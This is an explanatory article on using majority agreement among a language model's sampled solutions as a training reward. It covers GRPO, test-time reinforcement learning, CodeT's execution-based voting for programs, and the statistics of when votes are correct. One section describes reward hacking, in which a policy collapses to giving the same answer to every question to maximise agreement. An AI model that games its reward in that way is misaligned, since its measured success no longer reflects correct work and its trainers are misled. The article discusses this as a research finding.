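# Majority Agreement Among Sampled Solutions as a Reward in Reinforcement Learning

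## Training a model when the correct answers are unknown

Majority agreement can be used to train a language model without an answer key. The model writes many solutions to one problem, a short script finds the most common final answer, and training makes the solutions that reached that answer more likely. Two correct computer programs can have very different text, so programs count as agreeing when they behave the same way on tests that the model itself wrote. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it.

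Rewarding majority agreement attracts interest because problems without known answers are plentiful, but a model's solutions can agree on a wrong answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model with this reward. Its accuracy at first rose about as fast as in training with correct answers, but after longer training it gave nearly the same final answer to every question.

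### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Agreement-based training takes most of its procedure from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the correct answers are known. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models after pre-training, though earlier work had used much the same method for mathematics alone.

A training step begins with a problem and several complete responses to it, called rollouts, each containing step-by-step reasoning and a final answer. A deterministic program then checks each rollout. For math problems, it compares the final answer with a known one, and for coding problems, it runs the rollout's code against a test suite. These are the two standard cases in *DéjàQ* (2026). A rollout gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A reward based on a known correct answer or trusted tests is called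 a gold reward.

The last part of the step changes the model. Researchers call the model in training the policy and write it π_θ(y | x): the probability, given the current parameters θ, of response y to prompt x. Training tries to raise the average reward J, and the direction of improvement has a standard form, which Shafayat and colleagues give as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],\qquad A(y)=r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[r(y')\right]$$

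The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. The advantage, A(y), sets the size and sign of the step in that direction. It is the reward of this response minus the average reward of the policy's responses to the same prompt, so training makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. Many recipes also add a penalty for drifting far from a reference model, usually the model before this training.

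Somebody has to estimate that average. Proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm, trains a second network for the purpose, commonly about as large as the policy itself, according to Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of the field. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the second network. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each rollout against the other rollouts on the same problem:

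$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

G is the number of rollouts in the group. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and eight rollouts end in 12, 12, 15, 15, 15, 15, 9 and 20. Under a gold reward, the first two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. Every token (a word or part of one) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a clumsy step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as a good one. GRPO then sets a limit beyond which changing a token's probability further in the same update brings no further benefit.

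When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also creates a bias in favour of lopsided groups, in which most rollouts earn the same reward. If only one of the eight rollouts were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each correct rollout when there are two. In general, when a fraction p of the group earns the reward, each of those rollouts has an advantage of √((1−p)/p). The calculation is the same however the rewards were assigned, so a majority vote can replace the answer key without any other change to the algorithm.

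### Where answers and tests run short

In RLVR, a program scores each response automatically. Yang and colleagues point out that each task still requires human supervision, because the program needs an answer or a set of tests for every new problem. These are expensive to produce in expert fields, and open-ended work may have no single target because several responses may be valid.

Coding tasks vary in how easily a solution can be checked. Masud, Wasi and colleagues' survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) classes writing a function from a description as easy to check, because a few unit tests are enough. Fixes for issues reported in a whole repository can also be tested, but running the tests takes so much computation that some training systems instead score how similar a fix is to a reference patch. For security vulnerabilities, running the code often gives little or no reliable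 signal.

Shafayat and colleagues go further, arguing that performance beyond the human level will require training on problems whose solutions no person knows, so nobody can write an answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, consider a more everyday case, in which the questions a model receives in use have no labels and annotating them at scale is impractical.

Those are good reasons to want a reward without labels, but the experiments involve a different situation. Both papers use mainly competition mathematics for training, where the answers exist and the researchers keep them out of the reward. The researchers need those answers to measure whether the training worked. We can only infer how far the results carry over to problems with no known answer.

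### Measuring accuracy and spread

Papers in this area often report two accuracy figures, pass@1 and maj@n. Pass@1 is the chance that a single response is correct. In their main experiments, Zuo and colleagues estimate it by sampling 16 responses per question and taking the fraction that are correct. In some other analyses they use one "greedy" response, which the model generates by always picking its most probable next token, so pass@1 figures from different experiments don't always measure the same quantity. Maj@n is the accuracy of the majority vote, meaning the fraction of problems for which the most frequent final answer among n sampled responses is correct.

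In the example above, pass@1 is 2 in 8, or 25 percent, while maj@8 is zero, because the wrong answer, 15, wins the vote. More often the vote helps. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Shao and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model scores 51.7 percent without voting and 60.9 percent when 64 samples vote. Agreement-based training is meant to exploit this gap. If the vote is right more often than a single response, the majority answer can be used to train the model's single responses.

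Researchers also track how spread out a model's output is, using answer entropy and token entropy. Answer entropy is −Σ p(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the fraction of rollouts that end in answer a and the sum is over the different answers. The eight rollouts above, split 4, 2, 1 and 1, have an answer entropy of 1.75 bits, and eight identical answers would have zero. Token entropy applies the same formula to the model's probabilities for the next token at one point in the text, and studies usually average it over a response.

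Token entropy and answer entropy can differ. A model may assign high probability to nearly every token and still split evenly between two answers, if the split comes from one early choice. The reverse happened in Shafayat and colleagues' failed runs, where the model produced a stretch of essentially random tokens and then a fixed final answer, so token entropy was high and answer entropy was almost zero. A training log that shows only token entropy can therefore look healthy when the answers have stopped varying.

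### From counting votes to training on them

Agreement among a language model's sampled solutions was used as evidence of correctness before anyone used it for training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 reasoned solutions per question and reported the most common final answer, without changing the model's parameters. They hypothesized that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, whereas mistaken solutions tend to reach different answers.

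On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, majority voting among sampled solutions raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The share of samples behind the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, so an answer that won narrowly was more likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues found the model's own probabilities much less useful. The model rated right and wrong solutions as about equally likely, and weighting the votes by those probabilities gave 74.1 percent, no better than a plain count.

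Majority voting can help only if the model already produces some correct answers. On a task of joining the last letters of four words, the 20-billion-parameter model UL2 scored 0.0 percent both with and without voting.

Sampling forty solutions per question takes a lot of computation, and Wang and colleagues suggested at the end of their paper that the votes might produce training data. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) did this with PaLM in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They sampled 32 solutions to each training question, treated the majority answer as correct (a pseudo-label), and fine-tuned the model on only the solutions that reached it. Accuracy on GSM8K with a single response rose from 56.5 to 73.5 percent, close to the 74.4 percent that voting had achieved before training. Voting with the trained model gave 82.1 percent. Accuracy also rose on six benchmarks outside the training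 mix, which is evidence that the model had not merely memorised its own answers.

Huang and colleagues found that wrong majorities on GSM8K tended to be small, which gave their procedure some protection against bad votes. Each solution that supported the majority answer became training text, so a wrong answer with few supporting solutions added little of it. A possible drawback is that training reduced the entropy of the model's output. Huang and colleagues suspected this because the sampling temperature that worked best for voting, a setting that controls how random the samples are, rose from 0.7 before training to 1.2 after it.

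In all of this work, the untrained model voted once and the labels stayed fixed. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) made the process iterative. In each round, the model answers problems, some of which it wrote itself, and is trained to prefer the response with the most common answer over the response with the least common one, provided the most common answer has enough votes. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) groups such methods by their shared aim of building the gains from sampling many answers into the model itself.

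### When the policy casts the votes

In 2025, Zuo et al. and Shafayat et al. used majority voting to compute rewards during reinforcement learning. At each update, the current policy generates rollouts for each problem, the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, and every rollout that matches it receives a reward of 1. Zuo et al. trained on the unlabelled test questions themselves and called this setting test-time reinforcement learning. Voting adds negligible computation because reinforcement learning already samples dozens of rollouts per problem.

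The argument for taking a new vote at each training step is that as the policy improves, its votes should become more accurate. Zuo and colleagues treat the initial model's voting accuracy as the upper limit for older self-training methods. They report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on a set of competition problems ended more than 20 points above its initial voting accuracy. Older self-training has sometimes exceeded that limit too. On three of the six benchmarks that Huang and colleagues trained on, a single response from the fine-tuned model was more accurate than the original model's vote. On OpenBookQA's science questions, for example, the accuracies were 93.0 and 90.0 percent. The gain that Zuo and colleagues report is much larger, though.

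The same loop can also reinforce errors. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, the correct answer is 12 but the most common answer is 15. Majority voting gives the four rollouts ending in 15 a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1. The other four, including the two correct ones, get an advantage of −1. The update makes the policy more likely to answer 15. The next sample will then probably contain more 15s, making the next vote more lopsided, whereas an answer key would continue to reward 12.

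GRPO also removes the protection that the small size of wrong majorities gave in 2022. By the formula above, the positive advantages in a group of eight sum to about 3.46 whether two or six rollouts give the winning answer, so a small plurality can affect the update as much as a broad consensus.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Gold rewards can be hacked too, since a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests. A majority vote is more vulnerable because the policy being judged also produces the answer it is judged against. Shafayat and colleagues observe that a policy that gives the identical response to every prompt earns the maximum reward. Yang and colleagues similarly note that the pseudo-label follows the model's own distribution and does not independently guarantee correctness.

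Training may seldom reach an optimum that exists in theory, and many runs have improved. But voting became attractive because Wang and Huang and their colleagues found that vote share correlated with accuracy, and they measured this in models that had not yet been rewarded for agreeing. This leaves open whether agreement still indicates correctness once a model is trained to agree.

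## How agreement becomes a reward, for answers and for programs

Turning agreement into a reward takes only a few lines of code when a problem has a short final answer, but it takes more work when the solution is a computer program. Zuo and colleagues published the code for short answers with their work on test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL).

### From 64 answers to a reward

At each training step, Zuo and colleagues sample 64 rollouts for a question. A script extracts the final answer from each one, and a vote among all 64 answers sets the pseudo-label. Rollouts that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The update uses only 32 of the rollouts, so the compute-heavy gradient step covers half as many responses, while the vote is steadier than it would be with 32 answers. Zuo and colleagues report that this saves computation and still performs well.

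The winning answer often has few votes. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students, the most frequent answer from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B made up only 16.6 percent of its answers, or 10 to 11 votes out of 64. About five of those votes would be among the 32 rollouts kept for training. GRPO would then give each of the five matching rollouts an advantage of +2.32 and each of the other 27 an advantage of −0.43.

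Zuo and colleagues train for 10 episodes on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and for 80 on AIME 2024, so each question comes up many times. If an episode is one pass through the questions, each AIME question gets 80 separate votes on 5,120 responses in all, and its pseudo-label can change from one vote to the next. With this training, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. The reward also works with algorithms other than GRPO. On MATH-500, accuracy followed nearly the same curve when Zuo and colleagues replaced GRPO with proximal policy optimisation or with PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps.

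The script also needs a rule for which answers count as the same. Suppose 12 rollouts end in 0.5, nine end in 1/2 and 14 end in 2, with the rest scattered. If the script compares the answers character by character, 2 wins with 14 votes, even though 21 rollouts ended in one half. The code released by Zuo and colleagues therefore groups mathematically equivalent answers before counting them.

### Ties and missing answers

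The published pseudo-code has no special rule for ties. It calls a standard Python counting function that, according to its documentation, returns items with equal counts in the order first encountered (*bpo-36057 Update docs and tests for ordering in collections.Counter*). A tie therefore goes to the answer that appears earliest in the list of rollouts. Because the rollouts are independent samples, each tied answer is equally likely to appear first, so ties are in effect broken at random.

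*TR-ICRL* (2026), which takes a majority vote at each reasoning step, explicitly breaks ties at random, as does the mathematical model in *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026). *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rules out ties by assuming two possible answers and an odd number of rollouts. With three possible answers, ties can occur even when the number of rollouts is odd, since five rollouts can split 2, 2 and 1.

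Ties matter most on hard questions, where answers scatter. In the extreme case, all 64 rollouts give different answers, so each answer has one vote and the first becomes the pseudo-label. If that rollout is among the 32 kept for training, GRPO gives it an advantage of +5.57 and each of the other 31 an advantage of −0.18. This strongly reinforces an answer that only one rollout gave. The pseudo-code sets no minimum number of votes, though a designer could easily add one.

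A rollout may also contain no answer that the script can read. The extraction function in *TR-ICRL* then returns `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. A plain counter treats `None` like any other answer. If 14 of 64 rollouts lack a readable answer and no real answer has more than 10 votes, `None` wins the vote, and each of those 14 rollouts gets a reward of 1.

The pseudo-code from Zuo and colleagues does not remove missing answers before counting votes. They cut off responses at 3,072 tokens for most models. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to the easiest MATH-500 problems averaged 2,339 tokens, so some were probably cut off before reaching an answer. A simple fix is to leave unreadable answers out of the vote and give those responses a reward of 0.

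### Comparing programs by what they do

A vote on the text of programs would seldom find a majority. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that one program computes with a loop and another with recursion. Both may be correct, and a third correct program may call a library instead. Counting identical texts would give each of these programs one vote, as if they were three different answers.

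What correct programs share is their behaviour, which a computer can observe by running them on the same inputs. Somebody still has to supply the inputs, and possibly the outputs that a correct program should return. In *CODET* (2022), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had the language model write both. Their method, CodeT, chooses one program out of many by what they call dual execution agreement:

1. The model writes a set of programs for the problem, 100 in most of the experiments.
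2. The same model writes tests. Its prompt contains the problem description, an empty function body, a comment about checking the function's correctness, and the word "assert", which begins a Python test statement. Each test pairs an input with an expected output.
3. A computer runs every program on every test and records which ones pass. The resulting table is a passing matrix.
4. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
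5. Each group gets a score, the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. CodeT returns any program from the group with the highest score.

Chen and colleagues adapted the idea from RANSAC, a 1981 algorithm that fits a model to data containing many bad points by looking for the largest set of points that agree. They score each group of programs as f(S) = |S_x||S_y|, where S_x is the set of programs in the group and S_y is the set of tests those programs pass.

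CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently and at random for a given problem. It also assumes that wrong programs are usually diverse, so two of them will rarely pass the same tests by chance.

Even when a model samples a program and a test independently, in separate calls, it can misread the problem in both. If it misreads a problem 60 percent of the time, it will produce many wrong programs and many wrong tests that those programs pass. The programs agree because they share a mistake, and the assumption about chance agreement doesn't cover that case.

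### A wrong group that wins by two points

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the sum of the first and last numbers in a list. For the list 2, 7, 4, the correct result is 6, but a model could misread the task as asking for the sum of every number from first to last, which is 13. Chen and colleagues found the same misreading in a sorting problem from their experiments, where the wrong programs ranked highest.

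In this invented example, the model writes eight programs and ten tests. Three programs are correct and five share the misreading. Six tests have the correct expected output and four have the output the misreading would give. Every list in the tests has middle numbers that don't cancel out, so no program can pass both kinds of test.

| Programs | Tests 1–6 (expect first + last) | Tests 7–10 (expect the total) | Programs × tests | √programs × tests |
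|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | pass | fail | 3 × 6 = 18 | 10.4 |
| D, E, F, G, H (wrong) | fail | pass | 5 × 4 = 20 | 8.9 |

The wrong group scores higher under the published formula, 20 to 18, even though most of the tests are right, so CodeT would return a program that adds up the whole list.

Any rule that selects the presumed-correct programs from a passing matrix can supply a reward of 1 for each program it selects and 0 for the rest. With this matrix, GRPO would give each of the five wrong programs an advantage of +0.77 and each of the three correct ones −1.29. Training would make the misreading more common, as it does when the majority numerical answer is wrong.

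The last column of the table shows the score that Chen and colleagues used in their experiments. They took the square root of the number of programs because, as an appendix explains, they considered passing more tests better evidence than having more programs that behave alike. With this score, the correct group ranks higher, 10.4 to 8.9.

Taking the square root of a group's size raises the number of wrong programs needed to win. With six right tests and four wrong ones, a group of wrong programs outscores three correct programs once it has five members under the plain product, or seven under the square root. If the tests split five and five, the larger group wins under either score.

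In one case from Chen and colleagues' experiments, this choice determines which group of programs wins. The task was to remove the vowels from a text. A group of 31 correct programs passed 170 tests, and a group of 41 wrong ones, which failed to remove upper-case vowels, passed 147. Multiplying group size by tests passed favours the wrong group, 6,027 to 5,270. Using the square root of group size instead favours the correct group, by about 947 to 941. Chen and colleagues compared the square root, a logarithm and the plain count on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems, using three versions of OpenAI's Codex model. The square root and the logarithm, which both reduce the influence of group size, did better than the plain count.

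Other cases can't be fixed by any such adjustment. One problem asked for the smallest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The largest wrong group had 16 programs and passed 102 tests, while the correct group had seven programs and passed 96. Any score that rises with both numbers would rank the wrong group first. The model's misunderstanding of the problem had affected the tests as well as the programs.

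On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, Chen and colleagues found that the weakest of the three Codex models had written a correct program but the top-scoring group didn't contain it. They attributed about 20 percent of these failures to ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and forgotten import statements, and the rest to the model failing to understand the problem. They acknowledge that the assumption of diverse wrong programs doesn't always hold.

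### How well CodeT selects programs

Despite those failures, CodeT was a large improvement in 2022. With one program per problem, code-davinci-002, the strongest Codex model, solved 47.0 percent of HumanEval problems. When CodeT picked that program from 100, the share rose to 65.8 percent. At least one of the 100 programs was correct for 92.1 percent of the problems, so CodeT achieved about two fifths of the gain possible with perfect selection. On MBPP, a set of simple crowd-sourced Python problems, CodeT raised the share from 58.1 to 67.7 percent.

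The gains were much smaller on hard problems. With the same model, accuracy on the competition-level problems in the APPS benchmark rose from 1.8 to 2.2 percent. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, it rose from 0.7 to 2.1 percent, with 1,000 programs sampled for each problem.

Chen and colleagues also tested each half of the score separately. With code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, ranking groups only by the number of programs gave an accuracy of 55.9 percent, ranking only by the number of tests passed gave 58.4 percent, and using both gave 65.8 percent. For the weakest Codex model, counting only tests gave 29.9 percent, which was worse than its single-program accuracy of 33.5 percent. Counting only programs gave that model 41.2 percent, perhaps because its tests were poorer.

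The quality of the tests made a large difference. With programs from InCoder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, CodeT reached 34.4 percent on MBPP using InCoder's own tests and 50.3 percent using tests written by code-davinci-002. The number of tests mattered less. With ten tests per problem, code-davinci-002 still reached 56.5 percent on HumanEval, achieving half the gain it made with several hundred.

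Newer models write better programs, but their tests are still often wrong. Taherkhani and colleagues found that only 35 to 51 percent of the tests a Google Gemma model wrote for the BigCodeBench benchmark were valid. To fix this, they reuse dual execution agreement, with the same square root, to choose a program, and then discard every test that program fails. If the chosen program is based on a misreading of the problem, this procedure keeps the tests based on the same misreading and discards the correct ones.

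Recent comparisons use CodeT as a baseline. In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on seven models with roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters, each writing ten programs per problem. They used HumanEval+, which adds more hidden tests to the HumanEval problems, and 438 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The averages over the seven models are as follows.

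| Way of choosing one program from ten | HumanEval+ (% correct) | LiveCodeBench (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 75.4 | 56.5 |
| By similarity of program text (CodeBLEU) | 76.8 | 57.4 |
| CodeT | 79.3 | 61.1 |
| Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning | 82.6 | 64.7 |
| Perfect choice | 87.3 | 70.4 |

CodeT still gains 3.8 points on HumanEval+ and 4.6 on LiveCodeBench, about a third of what a perfect choice would gain. Agreement on program text gains hardly anything. The benefit of CodeT varies a lot between models. On LiveCodeBench, CodeT raised Phi-4-reasoning from 73.3 to 83.4 percent but Qwen3-14B only from 83.0 to 83.2 percent.

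Cho and colleagues' method does better on average. It automatically searches for an input on which two programs differ, so it needs no model-written tests. However, it first removes programs that fail the worked examples in the problem statement. The problem setters supplied those examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of agreement. The comparison also used only ten programs, a small sample for Chen and colleagues' method, which they ran mostly with 100.

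### Agreement on outputs alone

A simpler variant drops the expected outputs, so wrong ones can't skew the vote. The computer runs every program on the same inputs, and two programs agree on an input if they return the same output.

This makes the vote vulnerable to programs that do nothing useful. When Chen and colleagues grouped programs by their outputs and ranked the groups by size, code-davinci-002 scored 55.1 percent on HumanEval, about 11 points below its score with CodeT. They attributed the gap to programs that always return zero, an empty string or nothing, which formed large groups. CodeT scores such programs low because they pass few tests, and a group that passes none scores zero regardless of its size.

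Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, deal with part of this problem by discarding any program that crashes, runs out of time or returns output in an invalid format on any input. That is the counterpart of leaving unreadable answers out of a vote. They then score each remaining program by its total number of matches with the others:

$$S_i=\sum_{j\neq i} m_{ij}$$

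Here m_{ij} is the number of inputs, out of K, on which programs i and j return the same output. Two programs that differ on one rare case still earn credit for the inputs on which they match, whereas CodeT would put them in separate groups if one passed a test that the other failed.

On LiveCodeBench, programs from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were correct 30.8 percent of the time on average, and picking the highest-scoring of 64 programs for each problem raised this to 41.2 percent. Launer and colleagues took the test inputs from the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would work if the model had to invent the inputs.

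Partial credit doesn't protect against a shared misreading. Suppose all n_c correct programs behave identically, all n_w wrong programs behave identically, and the two kinds return the same output on m of the K inputs. The score of a wrong program minus that of a correct one is (n_w − n_c)(K − m), so the larger group scores higher whenever the two kinds differ on at least one input. In the example with three correct programs and five wrong ones, no choice of inputs could make the correct programs score higher. CodeT's square-root score did rank them higher, because most of the expected outputs were right.

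Launer and colleagues also use agreement on outputs as a training reward, following TTRL. The selected program's list of outputs becomes the pseudo-label, and a program gets a reward of 1 if it reproduces the whole list and 0 otherwise. In another version, they build the list from the most common output for each input. This list can mix outputs from several programs, so it may not match any single program's list. Every program in the group would then get 0, and the model would learn nothing from that problem at that step.

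## Mathematical analysis: when the majority of one model's samples is right

Agreement is a useful reward only if the answer that wins the vote is usually correct. The simplest way to study this is to hold the model fixed, sample many rollouts for the same question, and calculate how often the most frequent answer is right.

### Two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each rollout is right with probability p. With an odd number n of rollouts, the majority is right when more than half of them are, so its accuracy is a sum of binomial probabilities:

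$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Chance that one rollout is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% |
| 45% | 41% | 31% | 16% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

Taking more independent samples makes the majority more likely to be correct if the model is right more than half the time, and less likely if it is right less than half the time. This is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 to describe votes by jurors. For example, if a model is right 40 percent of the time, each added pair of votes makes the majority less likely to be correct.

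### Many possible answers

Most maths problems have far more than two possible answers, so the correct answer can win with much less than half the votes. It only has to be more common than any single wrong answer.

If a model is right 30 percent of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 14 wrong answers, each wrong answer has a 5 percent chance, and the correct answer wins a vote among 64 rollouts more than 99 percent of the time. If one wrong answer instead gets 35 percent of rollouts and the remaining 35 percent are scattered among other wrong answers, the correct answer wins a vote among 64 rollouts about 31 percent of the time, and a vote among 1,000 only 2 or 3 percent of the time. Pass@1 is 30 percent in both cases, so pass@1 alone can't show whether voting will help.

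The number of rollouts needed to find the most common answer depends on its lead over the runner-up. If the two have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the lead after n rollouts averages n(p₁ − p₂) votes, with a standard deviation of about √(n(p₁ + p₂)). On AIME 2024, the most frequent answer from the untrained model that Zuo and colleagues used received only about a sixth of the votes. If the top answer to such a problem has a probability of 16 percent and the runner-up 12 percent, a vote among 64 rollouts puts the top answer ahead of the runner-up only about 73 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent would take about 470 rollouts.

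### What correlated errors means for a single policy

Rollouts for a given question are independent, as these calculations assume. The sampler draws each response separately from the same distribution, so if p is known, learning that one rollout is wrong doesn't change the probability that the next one is wrong.

The errors are correlated across questions, because p varies from question to question and nobody knows it in advance. A wrong rollout is then evidence that the question is one the model tends to get wrong, which makes a second wrong rollout more likely. If X₁ and X₂ record whether two rollouts are correct, and p(q) is the model's chance of being right on question q, then

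$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)=\mathrm{Var}_q\big(p(q)\big)$$

For example, suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on 60 percent of the questions and 15 percent of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 60 percent. Two rollouts are both wrong on 29.5 percent of questions, compared with 16 percent if their errors were independent. With two possible answers, a majority vote of 25 rollouts is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so voting leaves the accuracy at 60 percent. The 85 percent in the table applies to a single question on which the model is right 60 percent of the time, and a benchmark score of 60 percent doesn't imply it.

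When all 64 rollouts come from one policy, taking the majority answer averages out occasional errors and leaves the answer the policy usually gives, which may be wrong.

### Separating bad luck from a wrong favourite

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* expresses this distinction as a formula for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the most likely answer. The probability U that the vote is wrong is then

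$$U=B+(1-2B)\,V$$

When the most likely answer is right, U equals V, and the vote is wrong only if the samples happen to favor a different answer. When the most likely answer is wrong, U equals 1 − V, and the vote is right only if the samples happen to favor the correct answer instead. In the 40 percent row of the table above, V falls from 0.32 with five rollouts to 0.15 with 25, so the error rate rises from 68 to 85 percent. Having more than two possible answers makes things worse when the most likely answer is wrong, because a sample that differs from it may also be wrong.

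The paper also proves that V shrinks exponentially with the number of rollouts m. If each rollout is right with probability ρ,

$$V\le \exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)$$

This bound is loose at ordinary sample sizes. For ρ = 0.6 and m = 25, it only guarantees that V is at most 0.61, while the true value is 0.15. The bound is still useful because it shows that, as m grows, the average error of the vote approaches the fraction of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong. In the two-group example above, that fraction is 40 percent, and the error stays close to it no matter how many rollouts are sampled.

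Votes alone can't reveal this fraction, since a model that strongly favours a wrong answer produces the same lopsided counts as one that strongly favours the right answer. The paper therefore treats majority share only as a sign of whether the same answer would win again in a new set of samples.

The paper's experiments fit the formula but don't measure its two parts separately. In one, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model trained on 83 competition problems with 16, 32 or 64 rollouts per problem. With more rollouts, label accuracy fluctuated less and the model's own accuracy rose more steadily. A smaller V should have this effect, but label accuracy mixes both kinds of error, and the experiment covered one model and one benchmark. One could measure the two parts directly by sampling a frozen model far more times and comparing its most likely answers with the answer key.

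The result was more extreme for a general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter model that started at 0.8 percent accuracy on the AIME 2025 problems. During training, its label accuracy stayed close to zero while its majority share rose towards 100 percent, and its accuracy eventually fell to zero.

The paper also tests a fix that makes smaller updates on questions where the vote was narrow. It reports that the fix matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. In its results table, 18 of those are outright wins and four are ties. Every method collapsed in the other two, which were both on AIME 2025 with models that started at 0.8 and 0.3 percent accuracy. The fix addresses unlucky sampling, so it could do little for models whose most frequent answers were almost all wrong.

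### What a program selector estimates

The same distinction applies to code. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, treat selectors as different estimates of one quantity, the probability that a program is correct. A model's samples offer two routes to it:

- **From programs:** the probability that a newly sampled program behaves exactly like this one. The fraction of sampled programs in the same group estimates it.
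- **From tests:** the probability that this program passes a newly sampled set of tests. The fraction of sampled test sets that the program passes estimates it.

CodeT multiplies two estimates, one from programs and one from tests. Choosing the largest group of programs uses the first estimate, and choosing the program that passes the most tests uses the second.

Menet and colleagues call a model code-test calibrated if the two probabilities are equal. On a calibrated model, either route should choose equally good programs on average. The models they tested were not calibrated, and choosing by tests consistently did better than choosing by agreement among programs. They sampled ten programs and ten test sets per task. On 143 quantum-programming tasks, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave these results:

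| Way of choosing | Full matches only (% correct) | Partial credit (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among programs | 47.7 | 47.1 |
| Passing tests | 48.5 | 54.1 |
| CodeT (both) | 51.3 | 54.1 |

A random choice was correct 42.0 percent of the time. On 148 of the hardest BigCodeBench tasks, standard CodeT scored 37.3 percent with the same model, barely above the 37.2 percent for a random choice.

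Partial credit often helps because all-or-nothing matching is noisy. Suppose two programs agree on 80 percent of possible tests. They have an 11 percent chance of agreeing on all ten sampled tests, so a strict comparison usually scores them as completely different. Menet and colleagues prove that with m test sets, counting partial matches improves the signal-to-noise ratio of the similarity estimate (its squared mean divided by its variance) by a factor of at least m², which is 100 for ten sets.

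Less noise reduces the effect of chance in sampling, which corresponds to a smaller V in the formula for answers, but it leaves B unchanged. In an appendix, Menet and colleagues say that their results hold relative to the model's learned beliefs, not an absolute ground truth. A perfect estimate would therefore show which behaviour is most probable under those beliefs, and that behaviour can be wrong.

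### Where CodeT's assumptions fail

Multiplying the two estimates pays off if the tests supply evidence that the programs don't. Chen and colleagues designed CodeT on the assumption of independent sampling and diverse errors. A different team, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, turned such assumptions into a probability model:

1. All correct programs behave alike. They pass every right test and fail every wrong one.
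2. Each program is correct with one fixed probability and each test with another, all independently.
3. A wrong program passes each right test with probability θ₁ and each wrong test with probability θ₀. Each result depends only on whether that program and that test are correct.

They then proved that, for a fixed set of tests, the chance that a given wrong group outscores the correct one goes to either 0 or 1 as the number of programs grows. The correct group wins if its share of programs times the number of tests it passes exceeds the same product for every wrong group. This is the same rule as for answers, except that each group's share is weighted by the number of tests it passes.

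Under the third assumption, that condition is easily met. In their simulations, Chen and colleagues assumed that 20 percent of programs and 30 percent of tests were correct, with θ₁ = 0.4 and θ₀ = 0.1. They based these values on programs and tests that the model CodeGen wrote for HumanEval. With 30 tests, nine of them correct, the wrong programs are spread over so many patterns of passes and failures that no wrong group passing at least one test contains more than about one program in 1,700. By the theorem's condition, the correct group would eventually win even if only about one program in 9,000 were correct.

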